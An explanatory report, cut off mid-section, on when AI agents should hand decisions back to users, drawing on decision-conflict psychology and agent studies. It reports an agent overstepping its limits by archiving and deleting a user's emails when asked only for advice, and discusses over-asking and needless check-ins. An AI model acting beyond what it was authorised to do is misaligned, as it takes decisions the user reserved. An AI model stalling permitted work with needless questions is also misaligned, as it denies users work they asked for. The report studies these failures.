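# When an AI assistant should hand a choice back to its user

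## What it means for an assistant to hand a choice back

An AI assistant that only answers questions leaves every decision to the user. Newer assistants carry out tasks by searching files, running code, filling in forms, sending messages and spending money. Such a system is usually called an agent, meaning an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps and chooses the steps itself. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the agent's work as a loop in which it plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts the plan and repeats until the task is done or it needs something from a person.

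In the paper's example, a user asks Claude to submit the receipts from a business trip. Claude transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, and files the expense. Then the company's system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. Claude doesn't know the cap or what other rules apply, and the original request doesn't say whether to look them up. Claude might stop and ask whether it should fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive before trying again. Agents face such choices constantly, and a designer has to decide whether the agent should make the choice itself or hand it back, which means leaving it to the user.

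### Why instructions leave choices open

Suppose a user asks an agent to book travel to a conference in Lisbon from 12 to 15 May. The agent can read the user's calendar and pay with a saved card. It finds two flights that fit the dates. One costs $320 and has a long layover; the other costs $500 and is direct. The request does not settle which to book, and either choice gives something up, which psychologists call decision conflict. The agent would have little reason to ask if the direct flight were also cheaper.

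A more careful request would have helped only up to a point. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, recall Jorge Luis Borges's story of cartographers who made a perfectly accurate map that was useless because it was as large as the empire. A travel request that settled everything would have to cover the seat, the luggage, the airline, the longest acceptable layover, the earliest acceptable departure and what to do if the fare rises during booking. Nobody writes such a request, and people mostly don't need to. They leave out what seems obvious or unimportant to them, and sometimes they leave out something that matters. Someone who asks for a picture of a family at breakfast might not mention the wood of the table, which hardly matters unless the picture is for a furniture catalogue.

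Some evidence on what users leave out of their requests comes from *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study of two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, a system that searches the literature and writes long reports. In 176 of the 203 cases where a researcher reworded a question after seeing an answer, the final version contained information that the first had lacked. The missing information was most often scope, such as a period or a place (45 percent of the 176), followed by precise technical terms (37 percent) and preferences about the answer (33 percent). Three people are a very small sample, but these users supplied the missing detail only after seeing an answer that lacked it, which suggests that telling people to write better requests will not solve the problem.

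Whether a request is incomplete also depends on what else the agent knows. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when its words and the available context do not single out one sequence of actions. If the user's employer requires staff to take the cheapest fare, and the agent can read that rule, the Lisbon request leaves nothing open about the flight. The agent can fill other gaps with common sense. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says requests should be read neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may well want several, while someone who asks for an essay to flow better probably does not want its content rewritten.

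Users can leave limits unstated as easily as wishes. For example, they may not say whether the agent may use a saved card or how much it may spend. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on incomplete tasks, found that agents complied less well with limits that the instructions left unclear and seldom asked about them. It advises users to say beforehand which data the agent may open and which changes need approval, because permission to look at a report does not include permission to open the underlying records.

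### What the agent can do about the two flights

Five responses are open to it.

1. It can choose silently: book the $320 flight and announce that the travel is arranged.
2. It can choose and report: book the $320 flight, then tell the user that a direct one was available for $500 and how long the booking can still be cancelled.
3. It can ask which flight the user prefers. This is a clarifying question, one that asks what the user wants.
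4. It can seek approval for a single booking: "Shall I buy the $320 ticket with one stop?" An approval request wants a yes or a no to one action that the agent is about to take.
5. It can stop and explain why it cannot go on, for instance because the bank has declined the card or because every flight lands after the conference opens.

Clarifying questions, approval requests and explanatory stops are all forms of escalation, which means any stop at which an agent passes a matter to a person, but they give the person quite different things. A clarifying question gives the user the whole choice, while an approval request gives the user a veto over an option the agent has already picked. A user who approves a connecting flight may never learn that a direct one existed. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, uses both. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) explains that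 by default it requests approval before it runs a command or changes a file. When it stops on its own, the most common reason is to offer a choice between approaches, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

Silent choosing covers two situations that look the same to the user. The agent may have compared both flights without saying so, or it may have taken the first search result without noticing there was a choice. Wen and colleagues sorted three research agents' responses to incomplete questions into Ask, Assume (the agent states an assumption and carries on) and Unaware. Unaware was the most frequent category for every agent. Surprisingly, in three of the four kinds of incomplete question, the Assume answers lost more quality than the Unaware ones. This is probably because, as the researchers suggest, agents mainly notice a gap when it is serious. The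 comparison therefore shows that an agent can disclose a guess and still guess wrong, but not that stating assumptions does harm.

The timing of the disclosure matters a good deal. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), that company's counterpart to Anthropic's constitution, contains a case very close to the Lisbon one. A user asks for a business trip to London, with flights, hotel and ground transport, all booked through a saved travel account. In OpenAI's recommended reply, the assistant lists what it will book, says it will assume the user prefers non-stop flights, gives a total budget of $4,000 and asks whether to go ahead. The user can then correct the assumption and approve the whole plan in one reply, before the assistant spends any money. If the assistant reports its assumption only after buying a non-refundable ticket, the report comes too late to help. A report after the purchase is as useful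 as one before it only if the purchase is a reversible action, one that the user or the agent can undo with little expense or effort before harm is done.

### Two meanings of "defer", and a word about refusing

Writers on this subject often say that an agent should "defer", a word with two meanings. One is to put something off. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* recommends, in this sense, that an agent facing an unclear request seek clarification or defer action. Research on human choice also uses the word this way, for people who put off choosing.

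The other meaning of "defer" is to yield to someone. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, uses the word this way when it asks whether experts defer to AI agents. Fifty practitioners of causal inference analysed data with a coding agent, and a coin flip decided which of two defensible options each agent would favour. The experts went with the agent's option on 86 percent of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. An agent that hands back a choice defers in the opposite direction, to the person.

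"The agent deferred on the flight" could mean that it booked nothing or that it let the user pick. "Postpone" and "hand back" are clearer terms. To postpone a choice is to put it off, and to hand it back is to leave it to the user. An agent can do one without the other. If it waits a day to see whether the fare drops, it has postponed the choice without handing it back. If it asks the user about the flight while it books the hotel, it has handed back one choice and continued with the rest of the task.

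Handing a choice back also differs from refusing on ethical grounds, because the user's answer changes what the agent does. An agent that offers two flights will book whichever one the user picks. In a *Model Spec* example, a developer tells a library assistant that it can output any book in full, and a user asks for the complete text of a children's story. The assistant declines because of the author's rights, and the user's preference doesn't change that. When a model declines, Anthropic wants it to act as a "transparent conscientious objector", which may keep its reasons to itself but must make clear that it is not helping.

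An agent that refuses a task can look like one that is stuck, since the task stops either way, but the user's next move is different. The user can get a stuck agent going again by supplying what it needs, such as a new card number for the Lisbon booking. An agent that keeps asking "are you sure?" about something it will not do in any case confuses the two, and wastes the user's time by presenting a refusal as a question.

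### Preferences, defaults, expected value and calibration

A preference is a person's ranking of the options by how much they want each. Two travellers with the same information can rank the Lisbon flights in opposite orders without either being mistaken, which sets preferences apart from facts. The agent can look up whether the $320 fare includes a suitcase, but it can't learn from an airline's website whether a shorter journey is worth another $180 to this user.

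A default is what an agent does when nobody has told it otherwise, such as booking the direct flight unless it costs over $150 more. Designers need defaults because no agent can ask about everything. OpenAI gives its models the broad default of assuming that users have goals and preferences like those of an average, reasonable person, and skipping trivial questions. Instructions override this default, and hints in the context often do too. It works well for users near the average and badly for others, such as a student paying for the trip out of a small grant.

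The expected value of an action is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the wrong flight would leave the user $100 worse off than the right one, by the user's own estimate, counting both fare and travel time. If the agent thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the user prefers the direct flight, booking it has a 30 percent chance of a $100 loss, which is an expected loss of $30. Booking the cheap flight has an expected loss of $70. The direct flight is therefore the better guess, but asking the user might be better still, depending on the value of asking. That value is how much better the expected result is with the user's answer than with the agent's best guess.

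This reasoning depends on the 70 percent figure being accurate. An agent is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so when it is 70 percent sure, it is right about seven times in ten. Suppose the agent is 95 percent sure in cases where it is right only 70 percent of the time. It will estimate the expected loss from booking the direct flight at $5 when it is actually $30, and it will buy the ticket without asking. An underconfident agent will instead ask about things it could have guessed.

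### Over-asking and under-asking

Over-asking means stopping to ask when a guess would have been good enough. Each question takes the user's time and attention and delays the task, so the $320 fare may be gone by the time the user sees the message. Anthropic points out that an agent that stops at every possible question gives up most of the autonomy that made it useful, and its constitution lists needless check-ins on simple tasks among the faults it wants Claude to avoid. OpenAI takes a similar position in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, where it expects an agent to fill in missing details by itself while carefully controlling its effects on the real world.

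Asking too often can also lead users to approve requests they should refuse, because people who have approved many harmless requests tend to stop reading them. This habit is known as approval fatigue. Extra questions don't reliably improve the work either. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studied programming tasks in which an agent could question a simulated user before it began. Results often levelled off or declined as the number of questions grew. A model trained to ask about what was relevant and answerable matched GPT-5 while asking an average of 3.0 questions per task, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

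Under-asking is guessing when the agent should have asked the user. In the Lisbon case, the user ends up with a $500 ticket they would never have bought, or loses an afternoon in an airport. The error can be hard to see. When Wen and colleagues removed details from research questions, the agents' citations supported their claims about as well as before, but the reports covered less of what the user had wanted to know. A user may read a long, well-sourced report before finding that it answers a different question, and must then work out what went wrong and pay for a second run. Missing preferences did less damage in that experiment than missing scope or terminology, but this probably doesn't hold for booking flights, where the preference is most of what the agent needs to know.

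The evidence suggests that designers can't fix both errors, asking needlessly and failing to ask when necessary, just by adjusting how often an assistant asks. *CLEAT* (2026) compared several ways of training or prompting agents on a mix of vague and complete instructions. Agents that asked about vague instructions at similar rates could differ substantially in how often they judged correctly, over the whole mix, whether a question was needed. For example, a travel agent might make both errors by asking about flights when company policy has already settled the matter and staying silent when nothing has, and making it ask more often would correct neither.

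A designer therefore needs a way to tell when an assistant should hand a choice back. This report starts with how people respond to choices, because asking a user about two flights creates a decision conflict, and people facing one do not always choose. It then considers whose choice it is, since the assistant has no reason to consider asking the user about something that is not the user's to decide. For choices that are the user's, the assistant has to weigh the benefits of asking against the drawbacks, and it can do this well only if it can recognise doubt that only the user can settle. The remaining sections cover the effect of many requests on the same person, the wording and timing of a single question, and tests of whether an assistant asks at the right times.

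## What people do when their options conflict

When an agent asks its user to pick between a $320 flight and a $500 flight, the user may close the message and think about it later. Psychologists have studied this kind of postponing for decades, mostly with one simple design. Participants see one or more options, such as gambles, pens or laptops, and can take one, keep what they have, wait, or look for something else. The researchers vary the options and count how many people postpone.

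The best-known finding is that people postpone a choice more often when two good options conflict than when they have only one good option or when one option is plainly better. Forty replications, with more than 26,000 participants in total, have cast doubt on this finding, so the older figures that follow need some caution.

### The gambles and the pens

In *Choice under Conflict* (1992), Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir challenged the basic economic assumption that a person gives each option a value and takes the one with the highest. Under that assumption, conflict should not matter much, because the choice is easy when the values are far apart, and the person loses little by choosing the lower one when they are close.

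Shafir (2003) describes two of the experiments in *Context, conflict, weights, and identities*. In one, participants read a list of 12 gambles and then saw two of them. Half saw a 65 percent chance of winning $15 and a 30 percent chance of winning $35, which conflict because one offers better odds and the other a bigger prize. The other half saw the same 65 percent chance of $15 next to a 65 percent chance of $14, so they had no reason to prefer the second gamble. Everyone could either choose a gamble or pay $1 to add a third, drawn at random from the list. They played their final choice for real money. Participants who saw the conflicting gambles paid to add a gamble 64 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent in the other group.

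A person who always picks the option with the highest value would not behave this way. Paying $1 makes sense only if the new gamble has a good enough chance of beating the best one they already have. For the second group, that was the 65 percent chance of $15. The first group had that gamble too, plus another that some people would like even more (its average payout is $10.50, against $9.75). Its best option was therefore at least as good, so it had no more reason to search. It also hadn't learned anything extra about what a random draw might bring, because everyone had read the same list.

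In the other experiment, eighty students filled in a questionnaire for $1.50. Afterwards the researchers offered to swap the money for a prize that normally cost a little over $2. For half the students the prize was a metal Zebra pen, and 25 percent of them kept the money. The other half could choose between the Zebra and a pair of plastic Pilot pens, and 53 percent of them kept the money.

Judging by the first group's answers, about three in four students valued the Zebra above $1.50. Some of those students might prefer the Pilot pens, but adding those pens gives nobody a reason to switch to the cash. So if people choose by value, no more than about a quarter of the second group should have kept the cash. Under this requirement, which economists call regularity, adding an option cannot make an existing one more popular unless the addition brings new information.

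Shafir's explanation is that people often have no ready-made value for each option, so they work out what they prefer when they have to choose, by looking for reasons. A 65 percent chance of $15 beats a 65 percent chance of $14 for an obvious reason, whereas the $15 and $35 gambles each have a reason in their favour. Postponing such a choice can be sensible if more thought would settle it, but the participants who paid $1 for another gamble were buying another option to compare, not time to think.

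### Close options and clear winners

Tversky and Shafir attributed postponing a choice to the trade-off between the options. Dhar (1997), in *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, proposed instead that people postpone when the options are close in overall attractiveness, however many trade-offs they involve.

Dhar ran seven studies with students. In the first, 190 students imagined shopping for bookshelf speakers, an answering machine, a laptop and an electric shaver. For each product they could buy, gather more information or look elsewhere. The second study, with 300 students and a slightly different set of products, began by showing everyone the same five models, so that no group could form a rosier idea than another of what the next shop might stock. Averaged over the four products, these are the shares who bought nothing:

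| What the student saw | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| One attractive model | 41% | 36% |
| Two about equally attractive models | 52% | 47% |
| One attractive model and one clearly worse | 28% | 18% |

In the bottom row, hardly anyone wanted the worse model, yet its presence made students more willing to buy the good one. Dhar notes that estate agents use the same trick when they show a buyer several unappealing houses before or after a decent one.

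To separate the effect of closeness from that of trade-offs, Dhar compared pairs of attractive models that differed on two features with pairs that differed on four. If trade-offs caused the postponing, people should have postponed more often when the models differed on four features, but the gap was negligible. In a further set of products, including cameras that differed only slightly in shutter speed, focal length and weight, postponing still rose 11 points when students saw two products instead of one.

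Thirty students in another study thought aloud while they chose. They postponed 44 percent of the time when the options were equally attractive and 22 percent of the time when one was superior. When the options were equally attractive, those who postponed had voiced an average of 2.6 favourable thoughts about one option and 2.4 about the other. Those who made a choice had voiced 2.6 about the option they chose and 1.4 about the other. The postponers had also said more in total, so they weren't avoiding the effort of comparing.

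Dhar then kept the options fixed and changed the task. When students had to rate how much each feature made them more or less likely to choose an option, the two options looked more alike, and postponing rose by 17 points. In a study with cassette tapes, college courses and Friday-night plans, students who could take both options postponed about 21 points less than students who had to pick one.

The most useful of these exercises asked students to put a price on individual features before choosing, such as how many extra dollars they would pay for one more outgoing message on an answering machine. Postponing fell by 15 points. When one option was clearly better, the exercise made a difference of only 3 points, which could easily be chance. The students seem to have postponed because they didn't know how much one feature was worth in terms of another. A traveller who has already decided that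 an hour of free time is worth $40 can choose between the Lisbon flights with some arithmetic.

The students were making imagined purchases, with only a $2 fee at stake. But two findings by Redelmeier and Shafir (1995) suggest that conflict also affects experienced professionals. Gerasimou (2020) recounts one of them in *Decision Conflict, Choice Deferral and Power Logit*. Some doctors who would have prescribed a drug when it was the only one available prescribed nothing when they had to choose between it and a second drug.

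The other finding concerned neurologists and neurosurgeons, who had to decide which patient should have carotid artery surgery first. When the choice was between a woman in her early fifties and a man in his seventies, 38 percent put the man first. When other physicians were also given a third patient, another woman in her early fifties whose case closely resembled the first woman's, 58 percent put the man first. The physicians could not postpone the decision, so they may have chosen the man because they could not justify ranking one woman above the other. A conflict between two options can therefore push people towards a third option as well as towards waiting.

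### High stakes and crowded shelves

People also postpone a decision because it is important, even when the options are the same. In *Decision importance as a cue for deferral*, Krijnen, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans (2015) asked 200 people online to imagine a letter from their employer about a popular retirement plan that seemed to fit their needs. They could sign up at once or look for more information and decide later. Half read that the decision would affect about 80 percent of their retirement income, and 87 percent of them postponed. The other half read that it would affect 3 percent, and 69 percent postponed.

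Waiting is often sensible when the stakes are high, because a better plan is worth more. The researchers therefore tried to remove the advantages of waiting one at a time. In the second experiment, they told 302 people that they could switch plans or quit whenever they liked. Signing up therefore didn't commit them to anything, and waiting only meant saving less in the meantime. Still, 79 percent postponed the important decision and 65 percent the minor one. In later experiments, people showed the same tendency when the preferred laptop might sell out, and when waiting cost money and brought no benefit. Importance stopped making a difference only when one option was clearly the best.

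The high overall rates are partly due to the design, as Krijnen and colleagues acknowledge, because the questionnaire listed postponing as an answer. The gap between the two groups is more informative, and it is contrary to what people expect. When the researchers described an employer who brings in an expert to explain why saving for retirement is important, 75 of 100 people predicted that more employees would enrol, and none predicted that fewer would.

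Having many options is supposed to have a similar effect, which researchers call choice overload. In the famous example, Iyengar and Lepper (2000) set up a tasting booth in an upscale grocery store with either 6 jams or 24. With 6 jams, 40 percent of shoppers stopped and 30 percent of those bought a jar. With 24, 60 percent stopped but only 3 percent of those bought one. That is 12 buyers per hundred passers-by with 6 jams and about 2 with 24.

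The jam result has not proved typical. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 experiments and found an average effect of almost zero, although results varied widely in both directions. *Choice Overload* (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015) examined this variation and found that more options caused trouble under certain conditions, including a complicated set of options, a difficult task and a chooser with uncertain preferences. An agent that lists ten flights will therefore not necessarily overwhelm its user, but it is more likely to if the flights differ in many ways and the user has not thought about which differences matter.

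### How a choice can run out of time

Two formal models show how people could postpone a choice without deciding that postponing is best. *The dynamics of deferred decision* (Bhatia and Mullett, 2016) starts from a family of models that psychologists already use to explain how long people take to choose.

1. The chooser faces options that differ on several attributes. An action film might score 10 for excitement and 0 for information, and a documentary the reverse.
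2. The chooser considers the options over time, and evidence in favour of each one accumulates. The process is noisy, so the same person may not reach the same result twice.
3. If the evidence for one option reaches a threshold, the chooser takes that option.
4. If no option has reached the threshold by a time limit, the chooser stops and postpones.

Only the last step is an addition. Earlier models assumed that people had to choose, so they let the process run until something won.

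While the traveller thinks about price, evidence builds for the $320 flight, and while the traveller thinks about the layover, it builds for the direct one. In versions of the model where options compete, a gain for one holds the other back, so both can stay below the threshold until time runs out. If the direct flight were also cheaper, every consideration would favour it and it would reach the threshold quickly. Evidence should also reach the threshold sooner when both options are very good than when both are mediocre, which fits another finding from this literature, that people postpone less in the first case.

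Bhatia and Mullett show that an existing model with a time limit added reproduces eight published effects. Five concern which sets of options lead people to postpone choosing. For instance, people postpone more when the options share their good features and differ in their bad ones than when the reverse is true. The other three concern how being free to postpone affects which options people choose. Options that are average in every respect lose more support than options that are excellent in one. Presumably some of the people who pick the average option when forced to choose don't really want it, and would have postponed if they could. A simpler model without some of the first one's assumptions accounts for four of the eight effects.

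A time limit also implies that people should be more likely to postpone choices that take them longer to make. Bhatia and Mullett tested this by having the same people choose both with and without the option to postpone, and found the predicted link.

In *The Effect of Time Pressure on Consumer Choice Deferral*, Dhar and Nowlis (1999) found that people in a hurry postponed less when the options conflicted, while hurrying made little difference when one option was clearly better. The basic model predicts more postponing if time pressure only brings the time limit forward. It can account for the result if people in a hurry also lower the threshold and settle for less evidence, which seems a reasonable assumption.

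Gerasimou offers a model without a clock. In the standard formula for random choice, the probability of choosing an option is its appeal divided by the total appeal of everything on offer, and the probabilities add up to one. Gerasimou raises that fraction to a power greater than one:

P(a) = (appeal of a ÷ total appeal of all options)^p, with p > 1

The probabilities now add up to less than one whenever there are two or more options, and the remainder is the probability of choosing nothing. Setting p = 2 is like evaluating the options twice, somewhat unreliably, and acting only if the same option comes out on top both times. Two equally appealing options then each have a ½ × ½ = ¼ probability of being chosen, which leaves a 50 percent chance of postponing. If one option is nine times as appealing as the other, the chance of postponing falls to 18 percent.

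The formula may also explain why research on choice overload gives such mixed results. With two equal options, each with an appeal of 1, the chance of postponing is 50 percent. Adding a third with an appeal of 8 lowers it to 34 percent, because one option is now clearly the best. Adding a fourth that matches the third raises it to 60 percent. The chance of postponing therefore depended on whether one option stood out, rather than on how many there were.

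Under the model, a person with a single option always takes it, but about four in ten of Dhar's students declined a single attractive product. People postpone for many reasons besides conflict, such as not wanting the thing or hoping for a better price, and Gerasimou deliberately leaves those out of the formula.

### Forty replications

Both models were built to fit a pattern that may not exist. In *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral* (2022), Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson reexamined the published data and ran 40 replications with 26,703 participants. Some repeated earlier experiments directly, and others tested the same idea with new materials. They examined whether people postpone a choice more often when they have two conflicting options than when they have only one, more often when two options conflict than when one beats the other outright, and more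 often when the trade-off is hard, as Luce reported in 1998.

The results cast doubt on whether the earlier findings replicate. The three researchers conclude that finding a robust link between experimentally created conflict and postponing a choice will take further work. They were not hostile outsiders, since Simonson had co-chaired Dhar's dissertation and had written with both Tversky and Shafir on how people use reasons to choose.

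The outcome is less surprising given how small the older experiments were. The pen study had 40 students in each group, so the true gap between groups could plausibly have been anything from under 10 points to nearly 50. Dhar's first study had about 50 students in most groups. Suppose a second attractive product raises postponing from 41 to 52 percent. A study of one type of product with 48 people in each of two groups would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in five. The replications averaged nearly 670 participants, and a study of that size, split into two groups, would find one about four times in five. Dhar partly made up for small groups by giving each student four types of product, so this comparison slightly understates that study's chance of detecting an effect. Still, when experiments are small and journals prefer positive results, published effects tend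 to be too large, and some are not real.

Conflict between options may still lead some people to postpone a choice. Laboratory experiments have not found a robust effect of certain manipulations, but the effect could be small, or appear only for some people and some decisions. Gerasimou, in a revision dated December 2026, still calls it "a well-established fact" that people often opt out when they find options hard to compare. After 40 replications, that is too strong a description of the experiments, though most people have opted out for this reason in a shop.

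The doubt also applies more to some findings in this section than to others. Krijnen and colleagues changed the importance of a decision while keeping the options the same, so their result does not depend on the effect of conflict. Their experiments were larger than the early ones, though they too relied mainly on imagined decisions. The doubt is greatest for the claims that the 1992 and 1997 papers made famous, including the claim that adding a worthless option gets people to act, so a designer should not build an assistant around them.

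### Whether permission to wait improves the choice

If people sometimes postpone a decision because they don't yet know what they want, forcing them to choose should produce worse choices. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) tested this with real goods in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*. They begin with a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones and left with neither.

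Participants chose among five headsets of similar price but different strengths, such as a famous brand or a wireless connection. Each person went through all 26 possible sets of two or more headsets. One group had to choose every time, while the other could click "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the computer picked one set at random, everyone made a final choice from it, and one participant in four received the headset they chose. Winners who had postponed on that set paid £1 in the first experiment and 50 pence in the second. Winners who had chosen and then changed their minds paid £4 or £6. This resembles buying from a shop with a strict returns policy, where a mistaken purchase costs more than waiting.

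About a third of the people who were free to postpone did so at least once, and these people postponed on nearly half of the sets. The researchers then looked for contradictions, such as choosing headset A when B was available and later choosing B when A was available. Across both experiments, 71 percent of the people who were free to postpone never contradicted themselves, compared with 57 percent of those who had to choose.

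That gap overstates the benefit of being free to postpone, because someone who makes fewer choices has fewer chances to be inconsistent. Someone who postpones every time can't be inconsistent at all. Costa-Gomes and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the share of simulated random choosers who would have passed the same test. After the correction, the figures are 61 percent for the free group and 57 percent for the forced group, so most of the advantage disappears. The uncorrected gap was also statistically significant only when the researchers pooled their two experiments, and a third experiment, which used lotteries instead of headsets, showed no overall difference.

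All the participants filled in a questionnaire about how hard they find decisions. Among the most decisive third, being able to postpone made almost no difference, with 72 percent fully consistent when they could postpone and 70 percent when they could not. Among the least decisive third, the figures were 78 percent and 47 percent. This is one comparison within a modest sample, and the same objection about fewer choices applies. But it fits the idea that some answers people give when forced to choose are close to arbitrary. If an agent insists that a hesitant user answer immediately, it may get an answer the user would have reversed an hour later.

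The people who had to choose also seemed to become more consistent as they went along, although they got no new information about the headsets. Having to choose apparently helped some of them work out what they liked. Choosing can therefore lead to a settled preference, as postponing can, and it may do so faster.

### What carries over to an agent

An agent can use one idea from the human experiments even if people turn out not to postpone choices under conflict. When two options each have an advantage and nothing else decides between them, the choice depends on how much weight each advantage gets. An agent that cannot rank the Lisbon flights because it does not know what an hour is worth to this traveller has found a specific gap in its knowledge, and Dhar's pricing exercise shows what would fill it. The agent still may not need to ask, because options can also be hard to rank when they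 are about equally good and a wrong guess would do little harm.

The way people postpone decisions, however, is a poor model for an agent. Older findings suggest that people are more likely to act when a useless alternative appears beside a good one. Newer, more robust findings show that they put off important decisions even when they gain nothing by waiting. An agent has no reason to do either. Suppose it is about to ask which of the two flights to book when the search returns a third, costing $540 with two stops. The new flight is worse than the direct one in every way and gives the agent no information about what the traveller wants. If the agent now books the direct flight without asking, its decision process is flawed.

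An agent should also expect its user to behave like the people in these experiments. A user who is handed a choice may be no surer than the agent about what a layover is worth, and may leave the message for later. Krijnen and colleagues' results imply that such delay is most likely for consequential choices, the ones a careful designer would most want the user to make. Telling the user that the booking can be changed may help less than expected, given how many people in the second retirement experiment held off from a plan they could leave at any time.

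When nobody chooses, the default takes effect. Shafir gives the example of New Jersey and Pennsylvania, which both began offering drivers cheaper car insurance in return for a limited right to sue. In New Jersey the limited right was the default, and about 20 percent of drivers acquired the full right. In Pennsylvania the full right was the default, and about 75 percent kept it. Drivers in the two states may have differed in other ways, but they needed only a signature to switch, and by one estimate the financial consequences were around $200 million. A default also takes effect when a traveller doesn't answer an agent's question about flights. The agent books nothing, the cheap fare sells out, and the traveller ends up paying for the direct flight without having decided to.

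## Deciding whose choice it is

Before an agent considers whether a question is worth the interruption, it has to work out whether the choice is the user's. Anthropic distinguishes gaps that an agent can fill by research from questions of preference or intent, which only the user can settle. A designer needs two more categories. An agent has to decide how to do the work, which most users are glad to leave to it, and it comes across actions that would be convenient but that the user has ruled out or never agreed to. An open point can therefore be one of four things:

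1. a fact, which the agent can look up
2. a technical means that the user has delegated, which the agent can choose
3. a preference, for which the agent needs the user's answer or a good guess at it
4. a matter that the user has reserved or never authorised, which the agent should leave alone unless the user decides otherwise

Here is how the sorting applies to four requests. The last two come from *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of how often agents exceed their authority.

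| Request | Fact | Means | Preference | Reserved or never authorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book travel to Lisbon | Does the $320 fare include a suitcase? | Which sites to search | Is a direct flight worth $180 more? | Moving a client meeting to catch a better flight |
| Submit the receipts from a business trip | What is the nightly hotel cap? | How to transcribe the photos | Pay the excess personally, or request an exception? | Writing to the manager in the user's name |
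| Suggest which emails to archive or delete | Which senders has the user ever answered? | How to group the messages | Are old newsletters worth keeping? | Archiving or deleting anything |
| Find out why a program won't compile, consulting a forum | What does the error message mean? | Which threads to read | A quick patch, or a slower repair that lasts? | Posting on the forum from the user's account |

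In Zhang and colleagues' example, Emily asked her agent for advice about her inbox. The agent returned a list of suggestions, but it also archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. The threads were unimportant and the emails were promotions, so the agent had guessed her preferences correctly. It was still wrong to act, because she had kept the decision for herself. A good guess can save an agent from having to ask about a preference, but the agent still needs permission to act on it. If the agent is 99 percent sure that Emily would delete a message, it should put that message at the top of its list and leave it in the inbox.

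An agent should therefore first set aside any choice that the user has reserved or not authorised it to make, however confident it is. It should then look up the facts, which often settle the question, as an employer's cheapest-fare rule does for the two flights. Any remaining choice is a matter of preference if the user would care about the difference, and a matter of means otherwise. Choosing between two repairs that make the program work the same way is a matter of means, but it becomes a matter of preference if one repair adds a software library that the user will have to maintain for years.

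It can be hard to tell what a user has authorised. Conventional software lists exactly what each account may do, but people instruct agents in ordinary language, which leaves gaps. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, a user wants an AI agent to send performance dates to a booking agent. The AI agent also sent the venue, the city, the ticket tier and a short memo. A human annotator thought the extras went beyond the request, while the AI model that judged the runs classed them as ordinary context. The agent's technical access can't resolve such cases, because an agent may be able to open or delete a file without having permission to.

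Some choices belong to neither the agent nor the user. In the expense example, the user can decide whether to request an exception to the hotel cap, but only the company can grant one. Anthropic wants Claude to respect the right of businesses that build on it to make reasonable product decisions without justifying them, and the right of users to make decisions about their own lives. OpenAI (2025) ranks instructions by source, with a developer's above a user's. If an agent asks a traveller whether it may ignore the company's travel policy, it may mistake a yes for permission that the traveller has no power to give.

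### Reasons for leaving a choice to the user

Users usually know their own preferences better than an agent does. The traveller knows about a bad back, or about a friend who lives near the layover airport, and neither is in the calendar. But this becomes a weaker reason to ask as the agent learns, and an agent that has booked forty trips for someone may predict their next choice quite well. The experiments on postponed choices also suggest that some people have no settled preference to report.

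OpenAI nevertheless rules out deciding by prediction alone. It replaced the 2025 Model Spec with a new version on 29 October 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the relevant passage in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. A model may point out that the user could later regret sending an angry email, but it may not act on a forecast of the user's choice as if the user had already chosen. This rule would apply even to a model that predicted perfectly, so it cannot be justified by the user knowing better than the model. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises OpenAI's aim as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

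People may also value deciding for its own sake. This is hard to measure, because someone may keep a decision only because they expect to make it better than anyone else would. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), Bartling, Fehr and Herz found a way to separate the two motives.

In the first part of their experiment, one participant had the right to make a decision about a project and could pass that right to another participant. Whoever decided also chose how much effort to put in, and more effort gave the project a better chance of success. The first participant stated the minimum effort they would require from the other person to give up the decision. At that level, they should have been indifferent between keeping the decision and handing it over. Each option was then a gamble with known prizes and odds.

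In the second part, participants put a cash value on those same gambles, with no decision right attached. Suppose keeping control gives someone a gamble they value at 100 points. If they care only about money, they will hand over control as soon as the other person's effort makes the alternative worth 100 points too. On average, participants kept control until the alternative was worth about 117 points. A large majority valued the right to decide beyond its practical benefit.

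This is good evidence that people value the chance to decide, but less clear evidence about how they feel when the alternative is an AI agent. The participants gave up control to another person with interests of their own, which may bother people more than letting software pick a flight. They also made only a few decisions in a laboratory, whereas an agent might offer its user fifty in a day. And they did give up control once the terms were good enough. The result therefore supports counting the chance to decide as a benefit to the user, which a designer can weigh against the interruption, but it doesn't support an absolute right to be asked about everything.

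Another reason to hand back a choice is that the user lives with the result. The traveller spends the afternoon in the airport, and in professional settings, as Zhang and colleagues point out, other people may hold the user responsible for what the agent does. But users also live with the results of choices they would never want to make, as a patient does with the surgeon's choice of clamp. Other people are often affected too, such as the employer who pays the fare or a colleague who has to attend the rearranged meeting. Living with the result is therefore a good reason to give the user a say in what the work should achieve, but a weaker reason to consult them on how to do it, and it doesn't justify letting them decide for everyone else.

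### When neither option is better

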